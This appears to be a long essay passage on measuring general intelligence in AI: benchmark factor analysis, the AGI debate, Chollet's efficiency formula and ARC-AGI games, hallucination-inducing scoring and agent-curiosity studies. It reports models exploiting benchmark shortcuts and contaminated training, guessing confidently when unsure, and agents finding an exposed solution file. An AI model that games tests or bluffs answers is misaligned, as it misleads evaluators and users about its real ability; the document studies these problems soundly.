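Once a few models have taken a new benchmark, Epoch can estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope, then predict every other model's score from that model's index value. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version of the index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They then tried to predict a different kind of measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The index accounted for 85% of the variation between models in the logarithm of that length, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. Some of the index's errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

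Krakauer didn't test any predictions about benchmarks he left out. If his G is real, a model's position on it should predict the model's score on another test of the same general sort. But he expects new kinds of ability to add new dimensions, and G would be worse at predicting scores on tests of those abilities.

Zhu ran the most direct test. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional tasks and customer service in banking. Zhu left out one of these at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, compared with 46% for a prediction based only on release date and size. Using three factors instead of one average did only slightly better, at 81%. One weakness is that the eleven still included the other three work benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four together would have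 been a sharper test.

A model that does well on a dozen ordinary benchmarks will probably do well on another one. Whether such a model is generally intelligent is a separate question, and some philosophers and scientists think that such models already are.

### Chen and colleagues' cascade

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They propose a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence rather than one decisive test, and they do not use factor analysis. As Erika Johnson describes it in an article for the University of California, the first tier is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, roughly what a Turing test requires. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical and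 creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and his colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers.

Much of the argument is against requiring machines to meet standards that people also fail to meet. Nobody is free of error or competent at everything, so an intelligent machine need not be either. It also doesn't need a body or a human way of thinking. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main methodological point, that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. On this view, we should treat machines the same way, and models have already given us more evidence of intelligence than we ask of any individual person.

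The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that the same behaviour can be better evidence in one case than in another. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had long worked on making imitation apples and that some might be on the shelf. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and went to school, whereas engineers built language models to produce humanlike text.

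I think this is the best of the replies, because it explains why an unequal standard need not be a prejudice.

An olympiad medal or an exam pass is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, but it is still some evidence. Maudlin makes the stronger claim that output alone could never be enough, since a huge look-up table like Block's could produce the same output.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that success on benchmarks, even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of AGI. They argue that the original idea of AGI required robust performance in unfamiliar conditions. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold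 judgement and the models gave confident answers. A score for agreement would hide this difference. Some of their other evidence is out of date. For instance, they wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but Astra can now complete 12-hour tasks about half the time.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*, objects to the comparison with people because we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, whereas we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour. He thinks this mechanism explains what the models do without supposing that they are intelligent, and that AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. This standard seems impossible to meet, because every machine's behaviour results from its mechanism. A complete account of the brain's neurons would not show that people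 are unintelligent. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it does so, which might be by memory in one case and by reasoning in another.

A last group of replies concerns definitions. Chen and colleagues start from the common idea that AGI can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that they later dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans, although they themselves started from a list of human abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. These objections show that the conclusion depends on which abilities one counts, not that the models lack any particular ability.

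### From a common factor to a general ability

The correlations suggest that benchmarks have a good deal in common, but there could be several reasons for this. The common factor therefore may not help Chen and colleagues answer Subasioglu and Subasioglu's objection that the tiers of the cascade do not all measure one property.

Benchmark scores may correlate because they all depend on model size, even if improving at one task doesn't make a model better at another. Similarly, large supermarkets stock more kinds of both cheese and shampoo than small ones because they have more floor space. In Ilić and Gignac's study, according to Zhu, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. In Zhu's own data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend lowered that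 factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true drop could be zero. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77% when he made a similar correction.

Most of the factor therefore remains after the correction, which may be too severe. Later models really are better, as Zhu notes, so removing the trend also removes real progress. If computing power turned out to cause the factor, that would not refute the idea of a general ability, because more computing power might raise scores by producing one.

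Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

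A second component in Epoch's data is weak evidence for the contingent world, though it is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. Apparently Anthropic's work on programming agents didn't make its models equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they can't have trained for, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so can't tell what is unusual. A more direct test would be to give one of two identical models extra training in a single subject and see how much it improves in the others.

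Even if a deep common factor explains the differences between models' scores, it need not correspond to a part or process inside any of them. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a given typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. A pattern of differences between individuals can therefore be the opposite of what happens within each one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* accordingly describes its analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

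Factor analysis also doesn't measure how good the models are. It first rescales the scores so that every test has an average of zero, so a group of models that all do badly can have as strong a common factor as a group that all do well. Krakauer suggests that a single component should come to dominate as models progress towards AGI. In his own data, however, the component was stronger in the group that averaged 59% than in the group that averaged 80%.

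Finally, the factor depends on which tests are included. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. An ability that every model lacks doesn't affect the factor, because there are no differences in scores to correlate. In May 2026, when leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, an analysis of the usual benchmarks could have found a very strong common factor without showing that the models were unable to work out the rules of a simple game. The analysis also leaves out any ability that nobody has made a test for, such as inventing a concept that is in no textbook.

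## Learning efficiency as the measure: Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

In the spring of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 revealed a weakness that the usual benchmarks had missed, because it tests how quickly a model can learn something new rather than what it can already do. Several years earlier, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had argued for measuring learning.

### Why skill can be bought

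In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that it is reasonable to treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in a person but not in a computer. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have learned it, and whatever enabled her to learn chess would have enabled her to learn many other things. A chess program may get its skill from strategies that its programmers wrote into it, or from millions of practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a program as good at chess as they like, and it may still be unable to learn anything else.

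This is also Chollet's answer to people who complain about moving goalposts. When a program beats a champion, he says, the intelligence shown is that of the researchers who created it. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. A test of intelligence should therefore measure learning efficiency.

### The formula

Chollet measures a learner's relevant prior knowledge using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program that plays some game well enough is 1,000 bits long. If we could write the same program in 900 bits by borrowing from what a learner already contains, the learner started with 100 bits of relevant knowledge.

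His formula for a system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of { ω × θ × sum over C of [ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ] }.

P stands for priors, the share of the solution the learner has before training starts. Knowledge irrelevant to the task doesn't count, so memorising a cookery encyclopedia hardly affects P if the task is chess.

E is experience, the share of the solution that training supplies. Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If a learner gets everything it needs from the first ten of a hundred lessons, the other ninety add nothing to its E, while all hundred count for a slower learner that needs them.

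Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution still missing after combining what the learner contained at the start with the simplest program that gets every training example right. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner has to label points on a line and has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. When GD is zero, the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works in the test, and the learner doesn't have to adapt.

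Of the remaining terms, C is a possible course of training and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses after which the learner reaches the required skill, θ. Chollet says that ω, the value we place on that skill, is subjective. Someone who wants to measure humanlike intelligence would give a high value to tasks that matter to people.

Two imaginary learners both always reach the required skill at a task with a 1,000-bit solution. For simplicity, ω × θ is 1.

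| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits known at the start | 100 | 600 |
| Bits supplied by training | 300 | 200 |
| Bits still missing | 600 | 200 |
| GD ÷ (P + E) | 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 | 0.2 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25 |

A and B would tie on a benchmark that measured only skill at this task. On Chollet's measure, A is six times as intelligent because it reached the same skill with less help. If A reached the required skill after only half of the possible courses of training, its score would drop to 0.75.

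Under the formula, a system that can already do a task perfectly scores zero on it, because it already has the whole solution. Chollet accepts this, since he regards intelligence as a process and skill as its product. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, agrees that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and he doesn't present his as the only correct one.

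Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet's practical substitute is a test meant to give everyone the same priors. Its tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. This knowledge covers small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist, that they don't pass through each other, and that some things pursue goals. The test leaves out words, arrows, cats and anything else a person has to learn about. It also gives only a few examples, which limits experience.

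### Solving a grid puzzle

Chollet called this test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In this much smaller puzzle of the same kind, each digit stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

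```
Example 1               Example 2               Test

4 4 0 0     2 2 0 0     0 3 0 0     0 0 0 0     0 0 6 0
4 0 0 0  →  2 0 0 0     0 0 0 0  →  0 0 0 0     6 6 6 0  →  ?
0 0 0 2     0 0 0 0     0 8 8 8     0 3 3 3     0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0     0 0 8 0     0 0 3 0     1 1 0 0
```

In the first example, the shape made of 4s turns into 2s and the lone 2 disappears. This could mean that 4s always become 2s, or that the upper shape remains and takes the colour of the lower one. The second example rules out both ideas, because it has no 4s and the lower shape remains.

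Another rule that fits both examples is to paint the other shape in the colour of the single cell and then erase that cell. This rule can't be applied to the test, where the smaller shape has two cells. The solver needs a broader rule, which is to paint the larger shape in the colour of the smaller one and then erase the smaller one. The top two rows of the answer are 0 0 1 0 and 1 1 1 0, and the other rows are empty.

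### From grids to games

A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but AI systems did badly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text greatly improved their scores on other benchmarks but hardly helped on ARC-AGI-1. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which the model continues to train during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, then made a breakthrough. This history is good evidence that the test measured something most benchmarks missed.

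ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder. A solver might have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol means. People take about five minutes per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

ARC Prize believes that AI companies' models had trained on a great many puzzles of this type, whether or not the companies intended it. A developer can automate this by having a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, then training it on the reasoning that worked. Some direct evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning while solving a puzzle that ARC Prize had given it as bare numbers. In ARC puzzles 3 stands for green, but ARC Prize's instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

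In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with 135 games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, makes one move and sees what changes. A move is a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

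The designers avoided letters, digits, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. This is a practical version of Chollet's measure of how much of one solution is already contained in another.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and made them harder, with mostly different mechanics, so that practising on the public games would help less.

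### How people did and how the scoring works

ARC Prize tested its candidate games in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* report counts 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 participants. Participants played each game only once, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who usually tried each game finished every level. A randomly chosen participant would score well below 100%. All ten players finished the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were successful, and the private games are harder.

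To score a level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline, the median number of moves among the people who finished it, by the number the AI made and squares the result. If an even number of people finished, the slower of the two middle players sets the baseline. If the baseline is 20 moves and the AI needs 25, the level score is (20 ÷ 25)² = 64%. An AI that needs 40 moves gets 25%, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. An AI that is faster than the baseline can get up to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. (The equation in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text of the same report also gives 115%.)

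Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, and the weights add up to 21. If an AI matches the baseline on the first four levels, gets 64% on the fifth and fails the sixth, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.64) ÷ 21, or about 63%. It can't get more than 15 ÷ 21, or about 71%, without finishing the last level, however quickly it plays. The overall result is the average across games.

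At first the baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize switched to the median in the spring of 2026, because one lucky early choice in a game could make the second-best result almost impossible to match. The switch, along with a rise in the limit from 100% to 115%, added only about half a percentage point to scores. The squaring matters much more when models do badly. It gives a slow solution almost the same score as a failure, so we can't infer from a score near zero how many levels the model completed.

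### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. OpenAI's models then progressed as follows:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness preserving its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

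Other companies' models improved as well. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in late July, according to ARC Prize.

Some of this progress came from changing the test conditions. In the standard harness, a model keeps only its notes after each move and loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of the game cd82 when it could keep its reasoning and condense the older parts of a long session. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

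People remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play these games, so the harness that preserves reasoning seems to me the fairer comparison with them. The spring scores therefore probably understated how well the models could learn. But the models themselves must have improved a great deal, because Astra got 62.7% even in the standard harness, while three times GPT-5.6's official score would still be only about 23%.

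The harness also affects which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% to 49.8% when it loses its earlier reasoning.

Astra learned the games in very few moves, tracking their rules in its own compact notation. In a run that scored 98.6%, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. If anything, the comparison favors people, because it leaves out those who failed a level.

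Astra was efficient in some ways, but it was expensive to run. Its best run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Neither the ARC-AGI-3 score nor Chollet's formula includes the cost of thinking.

### How models failed, and how they can succeed for the wrong reason

ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why models were doing so badly in the spring. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

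Most often, a model identified what a move did but not what it was for. In cd82 the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth move Opus had identified that one key turned the bucket and another applied the paint, but it never connected the two.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, so knowledge that should have helped them sometimes hindered them. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for Breakout, and wasted moves testing ideas that made sense only in Breakout.

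The third problem was that a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models also had different weaknesses, which their scores, both below 1%, don't show. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to commit to it. In ar25, where the pieces move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

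Researchers disagree about whether the models could see the games properly. ARC Prize thinks they could, because software from Duke University that helped Opus 4.6 search its own history raised its score on a version of tr87 from 0% to 97.1%. But with the same software, Opus still scored 0% on bp35. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. The tr87 result shows only that Opus could read the pictures in that game, so perception may limit results in some games and not in others.

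Opus's lucky win on ka59 resembles the shortcuts that models use on other benchmarks. Melanie Mitchell's group has looked for such shortcuts in grid puzzles. In 2023 she and two colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of easy ARC-style puzzles grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside". Two years later Claas Beger, Mitchell and others asked reasoning models, including o3, to solve these puzzles and state the rule in words. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did and captured the intended concept less often. When the models received images, they got far fewer grids right, although many of their rules did capture the concept.

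The small puzzle above has a shortcut of this kind. In all three inputs, the larger shape also has the higher digit. A model that reads digits could keep the shape with the higher digit, paint it with the lower one and get the right answer without using size. A person who sees colours would hardly think of that rule. The two rules would give different answers on a second test in which the smaller shape had the higher digit.

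Beger and Mitchell's results give reason to doubt that high scores on the first two versions always came from the intended abstractions, though the results concern models from 2025, and the rule a model states may not be the one it used. ARC-AGI-3 is less prone to this problem. A misconception that survives one level will often hinder the model in the next, as it did in ka59, so a model that finishes every level in few moves has probably understood the game.

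### What saturation shows

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, and there are good reasons to agree. The private games were new to the model and differ from the public ones, and blind trial and error would have needed far more moves. When people work out an unfamiliar game like these in a few minutes, we readily say they have learned something.

The doubt is about how much Astra already knew before the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures skill and limits experience, but it can't measure priors, and Chollet's formula depends heavily on them. Suppose that playing a game supplies 10% of its solution. If a model starts with another 10%, its score under the formula is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If it starts with 70%, because it has trained on thousands of similar games, its score is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. By this measure the model would be sixteen times as intelligent in the first case,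 yet its ARC-AGI-3 score could be the same in both. In his 2019 paper Chollet said that developers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet has more than core knowledge.

ARC Prize keeps systems built specially for its games off the official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect what a company used to train a general model. A result from its own competition suggests how much special preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model. The system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public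 leaderboard. In ARC Prize's ordinary tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored no more than 5.81% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. The comparison is rough because the models and conditions differ. Frieder also didn't train the model on the test games, and attributes the result to a combination of many design choices. Even so, a large part of the 75.56% presumably reflects Frieder's intelligence rather than the model's.

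ARC-AGI-2 provides a starker example. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that competition's public leaderboard. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, yet it scored higher than the 2025 winner.

None of this proves that OpenAI trained Astra on imitations of ARC-AGI-3. Even if OpenAI did, Astra might have learned something useful from them, such as how to explore an unfamiliar system. One could check this by testing Astra on interactive tasks that look nothing like these games but require as much exploration.

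The tests are also narrow by design. They exclude language and acquired knowledge, so they can't measure how quickly a model would learn a new language, a trade or the customs of an unfamiliar workplace. The games have fixed rules and goals, as ARC Prize points out, so the player has to discover the goal but never has to decide what is worth achieving.

Failure on ARC-AGI-3 may be more informative than success. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that as long as the test is unsolved, we can be very confident that AGI hasn't arrived. But a low score can depend partly on how a model is run, since GPT-5.6 tripled its score when it could remember its own reasoning.

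ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. It will be harder to score than its predecessors because designers can't write an answer key for a task that calls for an idea nobody has had yet.

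## Recognising what one does not know

Somebody usually has to notice that an idea is missing before anyone can invent it. ARC-AGI-3 makes this easy because its games come without instructions, so any player can tell that there are rules to find. People rarely get such a hint in other situations.

When a customer asks the baker how much salt is in a slice of her rye bread, she says she would have to look it up, but she knows what sort of answer she needs. When she takes over a bakery with a wood-fired oven, she doesn't know how the oven behaves, so she bakes cheap rolls in every corner of it before she risks a large order. Before she thought of hydration, she noticed that her lists of weights didn't explain every slack dough, but she couldn't look up the missing concept because she had no name for it.

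People can recognise that they don't know an answer, that they don't know how a situation works, or that they lack the concepts to express the problem. A system might be good at one of these and bad at the others.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

People who can tell whether they know an answer are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Someone whose confidence is low can then abstain, which means declining to answer because they don't know.

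Most benchmarks favour guessing over abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average. As long as a guess has any chance of being right, it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. Developers choose and tune models by their benchmark scores, so they end up favouring models that guess when unsure, like a student bluffing in an exam. The team examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

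A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns

p − L(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering pay only above some confidence t, the test's makers therefore have to set L = t ÷ (1 − t). With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and a guess at 30% confidence loses 1.8 points on average, because 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8.

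| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average result of a guess at 30% confidence | Average result of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Some Indian entrance exams have used penalties like these, and the SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues also propose that test makers state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise decline to answer. They want this done in the main benchmarks, because few people pay attention to separate tests of hallucination (the usual name for a model's plausible falsehoods).

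Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the models were told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from admitting ignorance rather than from knowing less.

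Some ignorance is unavoidable, because many facts follow no pattern. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from regularities in its training text, as it can with spelling. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

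A finished system doesn't have to make these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe one that avoids them by combining a database of fixed answers with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but nobody would call it intelligent. Xu (2025) objects to such caution in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. Abstention is therefore evidence of intelligence only in a system that also answers questions it hasn't seen before.

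### Results from tests that penalise errors

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them in advance how much credit they would get for declining to answer. All four declined more often as that credit rose. But at the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining all 4,326 questions.

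As a simple remedy, the team also had a model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. With ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Newer models do much better on a similar test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test to measure both factual recall and the ability to abstain. A right answer counts +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, and the overall score runs from −100 to 100. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026 the firm removed the questions that had become too easy. On this harder version, *AA-Omniscience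 v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

Most of that 67 comes from knowledge. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half of the time. For two versions of Gemini 4, this rate was only 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came third with 8%. It can rank so high because the rate leaves out correct answers, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0%.

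Neither figure alone shows how well a model recognises what it does not know. Suppose one model gets 79% right and 12% wrong, like Fable, and a more cautious one gets 50% right and 2% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the first scores 67 and the second 48. With a penalty of 9 points, the first would score −29 and the second 32, unless the first declined to answer more often if told the penalty.

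Some tests keep the penalty for errors secret. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of assistants that search a collection of documents before they answer, deducts 4 points for each error without telling the assistants, to measure their default behaviour. Users rarely state a penalty either, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declines to answer at the right moments only when told the stakes has part of the ability, but in ordinary use it would have to judge the stakes itself.

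Developers can train models to judge their own confidence. In one version of the method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model states its confidence with each answer. The answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus a penalty equal to the square of the difference between that score and the stated confidence. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Stating 90% gives 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. The average penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calls a scoring rule with this property "proper".

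Calibration on factual questions is therefore another skill that a developer can give a model with enough training. It might not carry over to situations where nobody has asked a question.

### Noticing something unexpected

It is harder to score how well an agent recognises that it doesn't understand its surroundings, because the agent should respond by investigating, and there are many good ways to investigate. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting the complete solution to each task where the agent could easily see it. In two of the three existing benchmarks they used, Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) and SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, it was a command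 described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They ran each agent ten times per task.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the solution appeared on the agent's screen | Runs in which the agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models. In the most striking case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the AppWorld help text appeared in 97.5% of runs, but the model used the command in 0.5%.

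The agents do not seem to have ignored the solution because they feared a trap. The team had GLM-4.7, one of the three models, read its own reasoning and that of gpt-oss-120b from runs in which they had seen the solution but not used it. It found no case of suspicion. On AppWorld and SWE-Bench Verified, the reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. Ending the file name in "READ_THIS_FIRST" didn't help.

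The agents could use the solution when told about it. gpt-oss-120b completed 82% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when instructed to find and run the file, compared with 56% when the file was present without those instructions. When the file first appeared, a message asking the agent to reflect raised the share of runs in which it opened or used the file from 37% to 53%. But three attempts to train models to use such discoveries failed.

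When the team gave gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench Verified, its success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9%, but the share of runs in which it opened or used the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. An agent can therefore score higher while attending less to its surroundings. Instructions to explore first improved both measures, so the two don't always conflict.

The study covered only open models from 2025, so the best agents of late 2026 may behave differently. It may also be right to leave the file alone, since a student who finds the answer key on the teacher's desk should not copy it, and Gray Swan might well count the same behaviour as cheating. The study's measure counts both opening an unfamiliar file to see what it contains, which is curiosity, and copying from it, which may be dishonest.

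Even an agent that opened every file might not be investigating anything. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers often speak of exploration when they have only made a model's output more random or generated many attempts and kept the best. These methods make the attempts more varied, but they don't select the ones the agent would learn most from.

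Their example is an agent studying a new material that conducts electricity surprisingly well. The agent has two possible explanations, an impurity and an unusual crystal structure. If it picks experiments at random, it may heat the sample even though both explanations predict the same result. A curious agent would purify the sample, because the conductivity should then fall if the impurity is responsible but not if the crystal structure is.

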